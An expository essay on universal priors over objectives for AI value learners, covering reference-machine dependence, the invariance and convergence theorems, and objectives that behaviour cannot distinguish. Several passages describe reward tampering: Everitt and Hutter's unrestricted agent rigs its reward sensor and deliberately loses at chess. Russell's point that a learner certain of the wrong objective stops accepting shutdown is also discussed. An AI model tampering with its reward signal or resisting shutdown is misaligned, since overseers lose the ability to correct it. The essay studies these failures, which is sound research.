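# How universal priors over objectives depend on the reference machine and the ontology

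## What a universal prior over objectives is and which choices it rests on

A universal prior over objectives is a probability distribution that covers every objective a computer program can express and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. An objective here is a function that scores how good outcomes are, called a utility function in economics and a reward function in research on training machines by reward. Such a prior is one possible starting point for a machine that has to infer what people want from what they do. The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal to forecast data by weighing the programs that could have produced it. Defining the prior requires choosing a programming language, which determines how long each program is, and specifying what the objectives score. Both choices can change which values the machine ends up favouring.

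### A value learner at work

A value learner is an agent that holds a probability distribution over objectives, updates it on human behaviour or feedback, and acts on the result. Suppose a program books train tickets for Ana. It starts with three candidates for what she wants: a low price (probability 0.5), a short journey (0.3) and few changes (0.2). Ana then buys a ticket herself, choosing a direct three-hour train for £70 over a four-hour trip with two changes for £40.

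To learn from this, the program needs a planner, a function that turns a person's objective into behaviour, including their biases and errors. If people pick the ticket their objective favours nine times in ten, someone who wanted a low price would have bought the more expensive ticket with probability 0.1, and someone who cared about time or changes would have bought it with probability 0.9. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the corresponding probability, which gives 0.05, 0.27 and 0.18, and rescales the results so they add up to one.

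| Objective | Prior | After Ana's purchase | Score of train X | Score of train Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low price | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Short journey | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Few changes | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

For the next trip, the program must choose between trains X and Y. It averages each train's scores, weighting each score by the probability of its objective. Before the purchase, X averaged 0.73 and Y 0.48. Afterwards, Y averages 0.70 and X 0.59, so the program books Y, even though X scores higher on the single most probable objective, a short journey.

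This result depends partly on the prior. If the program had started from 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, the same purchase would have left X ahead by 0.73 to 0.55. In the original version, the odds between "short journey" and "few changes" are three to two both before and after Ana's purchase, because the purchase was equally likely under either. Those odds therefore still come entirely from the prior the designer chose.

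Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, put forward the general design. He argued that plain reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises a reward signal, leads to the pursuit of particular rewards that can come apart from what the designers value. His alternative was to give the agent a pool of possible utility functions and a probability distribution over them. *Value learners and wireheading*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, describes the decision rule: the agent looks through every possible future interaction history, meaning the whole record of its observations and actions since it started, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. In symbols, the value of an action a is

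Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h),

where h runs over histories and u over the pool. The inner sum is the train calculation again, with the difference that the agent scores each future by what it would believe about the objective if that future came to pass.

Dewey's 2011 proposal works with any distribution over utility functions that the designer supplies, so it doesn't itself contain a universal prior. LessWrong's *Value learning* says his agent considers "all possible utility functions", but the passage it quotes from him mentions only "a pool", which could be finite or infinite.

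Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, are more explicit about the prior, and their small examples show how much can hang on it. Their agent treats the reward it receives as evidence. A principal, the person or program that judges the agent, sees the state of the world s and emits a reward equal to u(s), where u is the true objective; the agent then discards every candidate that would have given a different number. The worry is wireheading, in which an agent tampers with its own reward sensor. Everitt and Hutter restrict the agent to actions under which the rewards it predicts match those its beliefs about the objective would lead it to expect. They prove that under this restriction the value of an action becomes

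Σ_s,u B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s),

where B is the agent's forecast of the next state and C is its prior over objectives. In the one-step setting of the paper, then, the agent ranks its permitted actions by the prior itself.

Their chess example shows the dependence. The agent can reach a neutral position or a lost one. The true objective, u₁, scores these 0 and −1, and a rival, u₂, scores them 0 and +1. With prior weights of 2/3 on u₁ and 1/3 on u₂, the lost position is worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, less than the neutral position's 0, so the agent tries not to lose. If the weights are swapped, the lost position is worth +1/3 and the agent tries to lose. The theorem still holds in the swapped case, because it removes the incentive to tamper with the sensor but does not establish whether C was a sensible prior.

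The theory requires only that C be some prior over a finite or countable class of functions from states to rewards. For a toy experiment with 20 states, Everitt and Hutter used ten functions, each built from a constant, a straight line and a sine wave. To favour simple functions, they ranked them by whether the line or the wave was missing and gave each a weight proportional to one over its rank, so the first gets about 34 per cent and the tenth about 3 per cent. The restricted agent recovered a consistent prior to high precision and chose only permitted actions, which in most settings meant leaving the sensor alone, while an ordinary reward maximiser always picked a state with a rigged sensor. This confirms the theorem in a case small enough to check, but the experiment wasn't designed to test the prior. The ranking also depends on a choice of language, since someone who built the same ten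 curves from other pieces could have ranked them differently. Everitt and Hutter leave open the question of a universal prior over objectives and how sensitive their results are to the class of functions.

### Why a short list of candidates is dangerous

Ana may care most about a quiet carriage, but the booking program will never infer this because that objective isn't on its list. The objective has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the probability stays at zero however many purchases she makes.

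Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives an example of such a learner. A robot, Robbie, serves a woman, Harriet, who values paperclips at 12¢. Robbie starts out certain that her value lies between 25¢ and 75¢. As it watches her choices, it grows more and more sure that the value is 25¢, the permitted value closest to the truth. In Russell's account, uncertainty about the objective makes a machine ask permission and accept being switched off, so a learner that has become certain of the wrong objective has lost its reason to do either. He notes that the error matters little for paperclips, but that the same error might concern the trade-off between quality and length of life for a seriously ill patient.

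Russell's remedy is to "always allocate some probability, however small, to preferences that are logically possible." Two of his examples show how much this demands. Harriet might value paperclips at 12¢ on weekdays and 80¢ at weekends. No single number describes that preference, so a learner whose hypotheses are single numbers has unintentionally ruled it out. Or Harriet might care about the climate, and Robbie might have a long list of her possible concerns that includes sea level, rainfall and hurricanes but not the colour of the sky. If turning the sky orange helps a little with the listed concerns, Robbie will do it. Russell therefore adds that a designer should never rule out attributes of the world that could matter to Harriet. He concedes that this is harder than handling a single number, and in 2019 he knew of no working system that did it.

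A universal prior seems to satisfy Russell's rule directly. It covers every program that computes an objective, so nobody has to list the objectives by hand. A program that scores paperclips one way on weekdays and another at weekends is short, so the prior gives that objective more than negligible weight. Strictly, the prior falls short of the rule, because there are more logically possible preferences than programs, and it covers only the computable ones. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, makes a similar point about prediction. Covering every computable pattern is very general, but it is still an assumption about the world, and a hard one to evaluate. For objectives, the assumption is that some program could compute what a person wants, which few people who build learning machines would dispute.

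The sharper disagreement is over whether any prior deserves to be called universal. Sterkenburg describes an established view among Bayesian philosophers that none does, because every prior expresses assumptions that suit some circumstances and fail in others. Similarly, in machine learning, every learning method needs some bias to learn at all. Someone who holds this view can accept that a prior should give every candidate some weight and still deny that this helps determine how to divide the weight.

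Russell asks for a broad prior but doesn't ask for objectives to be weighted by program length. He imagines household robots arriving in Berkeley with a "fairly broad prior belief", perhaps tailored to the American market, which they then adjust to the household. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a podcast interview, he suggests that machines could build a general prior about human preferences from sources such as books and then refine it for each individual. Unlike a universal prior, such a prior already contains knowledge about people. A learner could start from a universal prior and treat the books as its first batch of data, but it would still need a way to weigh objectives before seeing any data.

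A broad prior also has a drawback, which Everitt and Hutter's setup illustrates. When its actions are unrestricted, their learner prefers to lose the chess game and rig its sensor to report a win, because doing both makes u₂ look certain, and u₂ is easy to satisfy. An agent can manufacture such evidence only for an objective that has nonzero prior probability. A universal prior gives nonzero probability to every computable objective, including the one that assigns the highest possible value to everything. The case for a broad prior therefore assumes that something else in the design stops the learner from manipulating its evidence.

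### Program length and the weight 2^(−K)

A Turing machine is an abstract computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine when someone feeds it a suitable description, and general-purpose programming languages such as Python are universal in the same sense. The reference machine is the universal machine, or equivalently the language, in which one has decided to count program lengths. The Kolmogorov complexity of an objective u, written K(u), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes u on the reference machine. The standard universal prior gives u a weight of

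2^(−K(u)),

so each extra bit halves the weight.

If every string of bits counted as a program, the weights would have an infinite total, because the two one-bit strings would contribute 2 × 1/2 = 1, the four two-bit strings another 1, and so on for every length. The usual fix is to require that no program be the beginning of another, just as no complete telephone number is the beginning of another. The weights then add up to at most one, and the learner can rescale them into probabilities.

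Each extra bit in an objective's shortest program halves its weight, so three objectives whose shortest programs have 10, 12 and 20 bits have weights of 1/1,024, 1/4,096 and 1/1,048,576. If these were the only candidates, rescaling the weights to sum to 1 would give them probabilities of about 79.9 per cent, 20.0 per cent and 0.08 per cent.

Evidence can overturn odds like these. In the train example, one purchase favoured a short journey over a low price by nine to one. Three such purchases would favour it by 729 to one and four by 6,561 to one, so the fourth would be enough for the 20-bit objective to overtake the 10-bit one. A learner can do well despite a poor prior if it sees plenty of behaviour that distinguishes the objectives. But if behaviour is equally likely under both objectives, as with "short journey" and "few changes", the factor of 1,024 does not change.

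Any prior over infinitely many objectives must give very little weight to very long programs. At most a hundred objectives can each have a probability of 1 per cent or more, and a similar limit holds for any smaller threshold, so all programs beyond some length must fall below it. But a prior could still give increasing weight to the first billion programs as they get longer, and this limit does not justify halving the weight with each bit. For prediction, Sterkenburg sets out a theorem on which any positive weights will work in the long run, provided the truth is among the hypotheses. The formula 2^(−K) is a convention within that large family of priors, attractive because it makes simplicity precise.

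The universal prior also cannot be computed exactly. Finding the shortest program for an objective requires knowing which shorter programs never finish, and no general method can determine that. A real learner could only approximate K. Theorists mostly treat the universal prior as an ideal to reason about, and even this ideal depends on the choice of language and outcomes.

### The choices behind the formula

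The first choice is the reference machine. In the chess example, a universal prior would give odds of two to one for u₁ over u₂ if u₁'s program were one bit shorter. On a machine where u₂'s program is one bit shorter, the odds reverse, and the agent that avoided losing now tries to lose. This takes a change of only two bits in relative length. Since u₂ is u₁ with the sign flipped, a language designer could make either one the plain version and the other the one that needs a minus sign. Defenders of universal priors reply with the invariance theorem, which says that an objective's complexities on any two reference machines differ by no more than a fixed translation constant, roughly the length of a program that lets one machine run the other's programs.

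The prior also depends on the outcome space, the set of things an objective can score. Dewey's objectives score interaction histories, while Everitt and Hutter's score states of the environment, or in practice the agent's internal representation of those states. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) extends AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts its surroundings with a universal prior and acts to maximise reward, to a wider class of utility functions over interaction histories. Some of the agent's hypotheses predict only a finite stretch of history and then stop, which some theorists interpret as a chance that the agent dies. The designer therefore still has to decide what utility to assign to a history that ends.

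The outcome space depends on an ontology, the set of objects and distinctions that a model of the world contains. An objective stated in the model can refer only to these. A prior over all programs covers Russell's example of paperclips with a weekend price, because the model includes both the day of the week and the number of paperclips. It doesn't cover his example of the colour of the sky if the model records only things like sea level and rainfall. Every program that reads such a record gives the same score to a blue sky and an orange one, so an objective that distinguishes them has probability zero even though the prior includes every program.

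The last choice, how a program encodes an objective, gets less attention. The designer has to specify whether a program outputs a ranking or a number and, if a number, on what scale. Scores from 0 to 1 and scores from 0 to 10 can express the same preference for Y over X, but the two versions are different functions with different programs, and each gets its own weight. Scale also matters when the learner acts, because it averages scores across objectives. If "low price" in the train example runs from 0 to 10 and the other objectives keep their scales, the probabilities stay the same, but train X now averages 1.40 to Y's 0.88, so the learner books X instead of Y. Everitt and Hutter avoid this problem because their objectives have to match the actual rewards, which fixes the scale. A learner that observes only choices has no rewards to match, so its designer has to pick a common scale by some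 other rule.

Two designers could therefore both adopt a universal prior, watch the same person for the same length of time, and build machines that act on different values. Whether they would, and how much the machines could differ, depends on which conclusions about a person's values stay the same when the reference machine, outcome space or encoding changes.

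## What the invariance and convergence theorems prove

Defenders of universal priors rely on the invariance theorem and on convergence theorems. The invariance theorem limits how much an objective's complexity can change when a designer switches reference machines. Convergence theorems describe how the predictions of learners with different universal priors come to agree as the learners see more data. Nobody disputes the proofs, but people disagree about how much the theorems help a learner that has to act after a limited number of observations.

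### The invariance theorem and its proof

Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin found the theorem independently in the 1960s. Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes complexity as universal because any universal computer gives roughly the same measure of it. The theorem makes "roughly" exact. Take two reference machines, U and V, and write K_U(x) and K_V(x) for the complexity of an object x on each. There is a number c_UV, which depends on the two machines but not on x, such that

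K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c_UV for every x.

The proof uses the fact that U can imitate any machine, including V. So there is a program for U, called an interpreter, that reads a program written for V and carries out its instructions. Let q be the shortest program for x on V. Running the interpreter followed by q on U outputs x, and their combined length is the interpreter's length plus K_V(x). The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than this, so the inequality holds with c_UV equal to the interpreter's length.

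This length is the translation constant. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) uses LISP as an example. If U runs LISP, the constant is the length of a LISP program that interprets V's language. The constant is an upper limit on the extra length, since rewriting q directly in LISP might take far fewer bits. Its exact value also depends on how the machine detects where the interpreter stops and q begins. In *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021), marking this boundary makes the constant twice the length of the interpreter's description. When no program is the beginning of another, the machine can detect the interpreter's end without this doubling.

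Textbooks usually state the theorem for strings of bits, but an objective is a function from outcomes to scores. *PAC-learning gains of Turing machines over circuits and neural networks* (2021) proves the theorem for functions by the same argument. If q computes an objective on V, then the interpreter followed by q computes that objective on U. Both machines must score the same outcomes on the same scale, so the theorem covers a change of programming language but not a change in what the objectives are about.

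### How far the odds between two objectives can move

Swapping the roles of the machines gives a second inequality, K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c_VU, where c_VU is the length of an interpreter for U that runs on V. So when a designer moves from V to U, an objective's complexity can rise by at most c_UV bits and fall by at most c_VU bits.

A value learner needs to know how probable one objective is relative to another. On U, the prior odds of u₁ over u₂ are 2^(−K_U(u₁)) to 2^(−K_U(u₂)), and the logarithm of these odds, in bits, is K_U(u₂) − K_U(u₁). Rescaling the weights to sum to one divides both by the same total, so it has no effect here. The move from V to U changes the log odds by

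[K_U(u₂) − K_V(u₂)] − [K_U(u₁) − K_V(u₁)].

The first bracket is at most c_UV and the second is at least −c_VU, so the change is at most c_UV + c_VU. By the same argument, it is at least −(c_UV + c_VU). In the worst case, one objective's description lengthens by the most the theorem allows while its rival's shortens by the most it allows.

Suppose that u₁ takes 3,000 bits on V, that u₂ takes 3,010, and that each interpreter takes 500 bits. On V, u₁ leads by 10 bits, which gives it odds of 1,024 to one over u₂. On U, u₁ could take anything from 2,500 to 3,500 bits and u₂ anything from 2,510 to 3,510. Under the theorem, u₁ could do anything on U from leading by 1,010 bits to trailing by 990.

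Real pairs of languages may fall far short of these extremes. If moving to U makes both programs 400 bits longer, the odds don't change, because only the difference between the two increases affects them. The odds also have less room to move when the objectives are very simple, since a 20-bit program cannot become 500 bits shorter. But the invariance theorem doesn't guarantee that the two increases will be similar. For example, a language with a built-in command for train timetables would shorten the program for "few changes" but not the one for "a quiet carriage".

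### Why it matters whether the machine or the objective comes first

The theorem sounds reassuring because the two machines are fixed before the string x varies. The constant depends only on the machines, so it covers every string, including strings of a billion bits, next to which a 500-bit interpreter is negligible. As a sequence grows, its complexity divided by its length approaches the same value on both machines, and Sterkenburg describes this as the sense in which the choice of machine becomes inconsequential.

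If we fix the string first and choose the machines afterwards, no such limit exists. Sterkenburg writes that the difference between the complexities of a particular sequence on two machines "can be literally anything". For any string and any number, there are two universal machines on which the string's complexities differ by more than that number. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because each pair of machines has its own translation constant, which grows as the machines become more unlike.

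A designer choosing a prior over objectives is in the second situation. The objectives that matter, such as what Ana wants from a train journey, are particular objects whose size stays fixed as the learner collects data, so a statement about the limit of ever longer strings doesn't apply to them. The designer also still has to choose the machine.

*Realism about the external world* (2026), a paper on the foundations of physics that uses the same mathematics, describes how specialists handle this. They prove only theorems that hold for every universal machine, and they treat every numerical probability as correct up to a constant factor. That convention works for many questions in the theory of computation. For a value learner, it can still establish that every computable objective has a positive prior probability, but not that u₁ is more probable than u₂, since a constant factor can reverse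 the order. In Everitt and Hutter's chess example, that comparison determines whether the agent tries to win or lose.

### A limit on the cost of a poor prior

The outlook improves once data arrive. Suppose the ticket program observes Ana's purchases and, before each one, assigns a probability to each ticket she might buy. Its log loss on a purchase is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the ticket she chose. A probability of 50 per cent gives a loss of one bit, and 25 per cent gives two bits. With the planner held fixed, each objective yields its own forecasts of her purchases, and the program averages these, weighting each by the current probability of its objective.

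Compare this program with one that used objective i from the start. Sterkenburg gives a proof, only a line long, that the averaging program's total loss exceeds the other's by at most −log w(i), where w(i) is the prior probability of objective i. The averaging program assigns a record of purchases x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ_j w(j) μ_j(x) ≥ w(i) μ_i(x),

because a sum of positive terms is at least as large as any one of them. Here μ_j(x) is the probability of the record under objective j. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the result. It holds for every possible record, however long and however strange.

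Ana wants a short journey. The program gave this objective a prior probability of 0.3, so it can never fall more than 1.74 bits behind a program that gave it a probability of 1 from the start. After her first purchase it was 0.85 bits behind. With the alternative prior, which gave "short journey" a probability of 0.15, the limit rises to 2.74 bits and the program is 1.79 bits behind after the same purchase. Halving the prior probability adds a total of one bit to the limit over the program's whole life.

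Under a universal prior the limit is at most K(u) bits, so changing the machine raises it by no more than the translation constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) gives a companion result for data generated by a computable source μ. The expected total deviation of the learner's forecasts from the true probabilities, summed over all time, is at most K(μ) ln 2. An infinite series of errors can have a finite total only if the errors shrink towards zero, so the forecasts must become accurate.

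### How the predictions merge

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published a theorem about when two learners come to agree. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, sets it out for universal priors. The theorem assumes that the first learner gives probability zero to every event that the second considers impossible, and that both observe the same growing record. Their disagreement after each observation is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event, including events in the distant future. Under these assumptions, the disagreement goes to zero, except on a set of records to which the first learner gives probability zero.

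Universal priors on different machines meet the condition. By the invariance theorem, an objective's prior probability on U is at least a fixed fraction of its probability on V. Summing over objectives shows that the probability the U-learner gives to any record is at least the same fraction of the probability the V-learner gives it. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the corresponding fact for Solomonoff's original prior, which is defined by feeding random bits to a universal machine. There the fraction is 2^(−n), where n is the length in bits of the other machine's code, because that is the chance that the random bits begin with that code.

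The two learners' forecasts merge because of how the ratio between the probabilities they give to the record so far behaves. The fixed fractions keep this ratio between two positive numbers forever. From the first learner's point of view, the ratio also behaves like a gambler's fortune in a fair game, since its expected value after the next observation equals its current value. A ratio with both properties must eventually settle down. It would keep moving if the learners went on making different forecasts, so their forecasts come together.

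This theorem has three limits that matter for objectives. First, merging can fail on exceptional records. Sterkenburg points out that for any two of Solomonoff's predictors, there are sequences on which they never agree. Such records have probability zero if Ana's purchases come from one of the hypotheses, and Neth notes that all Bayesian convergence theorems have a similar exception. Second, the theorem gives no date by which the learners will agree, so it doesn't help someone who has to act tomorrow. Third, only the learners' forecasts of Ana's behaviour merge, so objectives that predict the same behaviour keep the relative odds the machine gave them.

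### How many choices outweigh the prior

When two objectives predict different behaviour, it is easy to estimate how many observations are needed to distinguish them. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the same as adding their logarithms. Evidence can therefore be measured in bits, like program length, with each bit doubling the odds.

A common model of human choice, used widely in reward learning, sets the odds of choosing one option over another at e to the power of the difference in their scores. If the scores differ by one, the person picks the better option with probability 73.1 per cent and the other with 26.9 per cent. If two objectives favour opposite options in every comparison, each by this margin, then each time the person picks the option the true objective favours, the log odds between the objectives move towards the true one by log₂(0.731/0.269)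 = 1.44 bits. Each time the person picks the other option, the log odds move back by the same amount. The average gain is (0.731 − 0.269) × 1.44, or about 0.67 bits per comparison.

If the true objective's description on the reference machine is 1,000 bits longer than its rival's, as two 500-bit interpreters would allow, the learner needs about 1,500 comparisons to make the two equally probable. If the objectives disagree on only one comparison in a hundred, it needs about 150,000. At one comparison a minute, a person could supply 1,500 in 25 hours, but 150,000 would take 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

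The reliability of the person's choices makes a large difference:

| Chance of choosing the favoured option | Average evidence per comparison | Comparisons to offset 1,000 bits | If the objectives disagree on 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.029 bits | 34,500 | 3.45 million |
| 73.1% | 0.67 bits | 1,500 | 150,000 |
| 90% | 2.54 bits | 394 | 39,400 |
| 99% | 6.50 bits | 154 | 15,400 |

The learner switches to the true objective abruptly. After 1,000 comparisons at 73.1 per cent, it has recovered about 667 bits, but the true objective is still 333 bits behind, so the learner remains practically certain of the wrong one. The two objectives become equally probable around the 1,500th comparison, though chance can shift that point by about 75 comparisons either way. About 15 comparisons later, the true objective leads by a thousand to one.

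Throughout the first 1,500 comparisons, the learner forecasts as though the wrong objective were true, adding an average of 0.67 bits of log loss each time. The total is about 1,000 bits, which the bound allows. This is a respectable forecasting result because the total is finite and the learner never incurs it again. But log loss only measures how well the learner predicts Ana. If the learner also books her tickets during that period, it books them for the wrong objective, and the bound doesn't limit how bad those journeys are for her.

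Rare disagreement is harder to detect from outside. When the objectives disagree on 1 per cent of comparisons, the learner's forecasts incur less than 0.007 extra bits of loss per comparison, so a test of its predictive accuracy would show almost nothing wrong. A learner that chose its own questions could in principle finish in 1,500 comparisons by asking only about those in dispute. However, a learner that puts the odds at 2^1,000 to one expects to gain almost nothing from asking, so someone else would have to choose the questions.

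All these figures scale with the translation constant. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* quotes Kolmogorov, who supposed that reasonable machines would give estimates differing by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. A 300-bit deficit would take about 450 comparisons to offset at 73.1 per cent, and a 20,000-bit deficit would take about 30,000. Kolmogorov was stating an expectation about what counts as a reasonable machine, and the constant for any particular pair of languages has to be measured.

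### Neth's dilemma

The argument so far assumes that the learner can use a universal prior, which no computer can calculate. Neth argues that this assumption matters more than defenders of universal priors acknowledge.

Neth begins with an example adapted from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called an object "grue" if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Every green emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the two hypotheses disagree about the next one. Neth represents them with short Python programs. The green program is a two-line loop that prints zeros for ever, while the grue program needs a counter so that it can print ten zeros and then ones for ever. The green program is shorter in Python, so a universal prior favours it and predicts another zero after the first ten. On a machine that Neth calls "gruesome",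 whose basic operations suit the second pattern, the grue program is shorter, so the prior predicts a one instead.

Defenders reply that more data will bring the two machines' predictions together. They answer the objection that universal priors are uncomputable by saying that computers can approximate them, for instance by stopping the search for shorter programs after a fixed time. Neth argues that nobody can give both replies at once, because computable approximations don't always merge in their predictions.

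His argument uses a construction that Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable prior p, the construction defines a sequence of zeros and ones that p predicts badly. The sequence starts with zero. Each later digit is a one if p gives a one a probability below one half at that step, and a zero otherwise. The sequence is computable because p is. But after the first digit, p never gives the next digit a probability above one half, so it gives the whole infinite sequence a probability of zero. Therefore, no computable prior can cover every computable pattern.

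Different priors fail to learn different sequences. Neth's simplest case is the prior that treats the digits as tosses of a fair coin. Putnam's recipe applied to this prior produces an endless run of zeros. A second computable prior might be certain of that run. As the zeros arrive, the first prior will always give the next zero a probability of 50 per cent, while the second will always give it 100 per cent. Neth also draws on a 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart, which shows that if one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

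A defender could insist that all acceptable approximations rule out the same things. The approximations would then merge, but they would all rule out some computable pattern, which is what adopting a universal prior was meant to avoid. A referee suggested another defence to Neth: the learner really holds the uncomputable prior and uses approximations only to report it. Neth answers that a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior, though he admits that it is hard to say what makes an agent have one prior rather than another.

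Sterkenburg likewise observes that two computable approximations need not come to agree. He adds that any computable prediction method counts as an approximation to a universal prior on some machine, because one can define a machine that emulates only that method within the chosen limits on time and program length. Advice to approximate "the" universal prior therefore rules out no computable prediction method until someone specifies the machine.

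The dilemma shows that agreement isn't guaranteed, not that practical learners will disagree. Two learners that give positive weight to every objective on the same list still merge, whatever the weights, because neither rules out anything the other allows. A cut-off on program length threatens this because it can give the learners different lists. Suppose two designers each keep every objective with a program shorter than 5,000 bits, one in LISP and the other in Python. An objective that takes 4,900 bits in LISP and 5,100 in Python is on only the first list. With exact universal priors, the change of language would have shifted its odds by a finite number of bits, which enough choices could offset. With the cut-off, the Python learner gives it a probability of zero and can never infer it.

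Even an approximation that rules nothing out can make large errors in environments with low prior weight. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, study a predictor whose expected log loss is within η bits of the ideal when a universal prior generates the data. They measure total squared error in a particular environment, meaning a source of data, which here would be a person with a particular objective. If the environment has prior weight w, the ideal predictor's error is at most of order log(1/w). The approximation can add an error of order η/w, and they prove that no better guarantee is possible. If w is one in a million and η is 0.001, the ideal term is about 20 and the added term about 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

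Their construction shows how such a small gap leads to such poor predictions. The approximate predictor matches the ideal one unless the data begin with a particular sequence that is very unlikely under the prior, after which it predicts at random for a long time. Because the sequence is so unlikely, this hardly affects the predictor's average performance under the prior. But in the one environment that always begins with that sequence, the predictor always goes through this long period of random prediction.

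The reference machine therefore affects exact and approximate learners differently. For an exact learner, a shift of 30 bits against the true objective adds 30 bits to the upper bound on its log loss. For an approximate learner, the same shift can multiply the term η/w by 2^30, about a billion. Li and Teng also prove that the extra error is only of order η when averaged over all environments using the prior's own weights. This is reassuring for a system that encounters people's objectives in the proportions its prior assigns, but nobody has argued that those objectives occur in proportion to 2^(−K) for some programming language. For a value learner, the worst case therefore deserves at least as much attention as the average.

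### Background knowledge as a remedy

Rathmanner and Hutter concede that when the record is short, one can always choose a reference machine that makes the learner predict any continuation one likes. They argue that this problem fades as the record lengthens, and that a designer can lengthen it immediately by placing existing knowledge, at the extreme all of scientific knowledge, before the new data. The learner then predicts the continuation of the combined record. Because that record is long even when there is little new data, in their view the reference machine has little influence on the forecasts.

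Their second method measures complexity with y given to the machine as an extra input. A hypothesis that takes many bits to describe by itself may take few when the machine can refer to y. Their example is a sequence that repeats one image, where the image has a complexity of about a million bits. Before the learner has seen the image, the bound on its total error is around a million. Afterward, the bound on its future error is small, because an instruction to copy the image is enough to describe the rest of the sequence. Similarly, a library about human life might shorten the description of Ana's objective to something like "an ordinary commuter who hates changing trains".

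This is a persuasive answer to the ordinary problem of short data, and it resembles Russell's proposal that machines first learn about human preferences from books. It doesn't escape Neth's dilemma, since it relies on the same convergence and a real learner would still have to approximate the prior. Supplying y as an extra input doesn't reduce the translation constant either. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* states the invariance theorem for complexity relative to background information, with a single constant for every x and every y. A reference machine that gives extra weight to a particular objective can still do so when y contains a large amount of background information.

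The text y helps only to the extent that it is more probable under the true objective than under its rival, so its length is also a poor guide to its value. As with preference comparisons, offsetting a 1,000-bit deficit requires text that is 2^1,000 times more probable under the true objective. A few thousand pages in which people explain why they took one train and not another might be enough, but a billion words of chemistry that are equally probable under both objectives would leave the odds set by the reference machine unchanged.

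## Objectives that no behavioural data can tell apart

Two learners with different reference machines can come to make identical forecasts of what Ana will buy and still disagree for ever about what she wants. This can happen because some hypotheses are observationally equivalent, meaning that they give the same probability to all the data a learner could receive, so no purchase is evidence for one over another.

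### Why the prior odds never change

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they give to the data. If the hypotheses are observationally equivalent, this ratio is 1 for every possible record of behaviour, so the posterior odds always equal the prior odds. Under a universal prior, the reference machine therefore sets those odds permanently. No amount of behavioural data can reduce a 1,000-bit deficit between such hypotheses, though about 1,500 informative comparisons could offset it if the hypotheses predicted different behaviour.

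Statisticians meet the same problem whenever their data don't determine every unknown. Gustafson (2020), in *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification*, splits the unknowns into a part φ that affects the data and a part λ that doesn't affect them once φ is fixed. No dataset changes the distribution of λ given φ. In his example, an HIV survey, 699 people tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 results went missing. The records contain no evidence about how many of the missing results were positive, so an analyst who starts out thinking every share equally likely still thinks so at the end. Testing ten million people in the same way, with the same proportions, would show only that between 6.6 and 11.2 per cent of people had HIV, and beliefs within that range would still come from the prior.

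The odds are permanent between complete hypotheses, and a complete hypothesis about Ana includes a planner as well as an objective. The odds between partial hypotheses can change, as Gustafson's survey shows. He compares a model in which results go missing at random with a model that doesn't assume this, and gives each a probability of one half. The survey can't test the assumption directly, yet the 787 samples raise its probability to 0.789, because the two models assign different probabilities to how many results will go missing, and the actual share was more probable under the missing-at-random model. With more data in the same proportions, the odds would settle near 3.8 to one.

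Similarly, the probability that Ana wants few changes, summed over all planners, can rise or fall as she buys tickets, because her purchases shift probability between groups of equivalent hypotheses. Once the learner knows her behaviour completely, only one group is left, and the prior alone determines how the probability divides within it. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a suitable prior can sometimes identify a quantity that the data alone leave open, but only because the prior connects the quantity to the data.

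### An objective and its negative

The most damaging case involves an objective R and its negative −R, which gives every outcome the opposite score. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a poker hand in which both are natural readings. Alice has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and infer from the cards that he probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the two objectives are exact negatives.

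Watching Alice play other hands, especially when she knows Bob's cards, can settle the question only if the learner already has a fixed idea of how people turn objectives into behaviour. Let p be the planner that produces Alice's play from the objective R, and let −p be the planner that does with any objective what p would do with its negative. Given the objective −R, the planner −p does what p would do with −(−R), which is R. So the pairs (p, R) and (−p, −R) produce the same play in every possible hand.

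Suppose these are the only two candidates and the shortest program for (p, R) is 3 bits shorter. The odds are 8 to 1, the probabilities are 8/9 and 1/9, and the learner's average objective is

(8/9)·R + (1/9)·(−R) = (7/9)·R ≈ 0.78R.

Maximising 0.78R leads to the same choices as maximising R, so the learner helps Alice. On a machine that reverses the 3 bits, the average is −0.78R and the learner works against her in every hand. The two learners forecast her play identically from the first hand, so no test of their predictions can show which one helps her.

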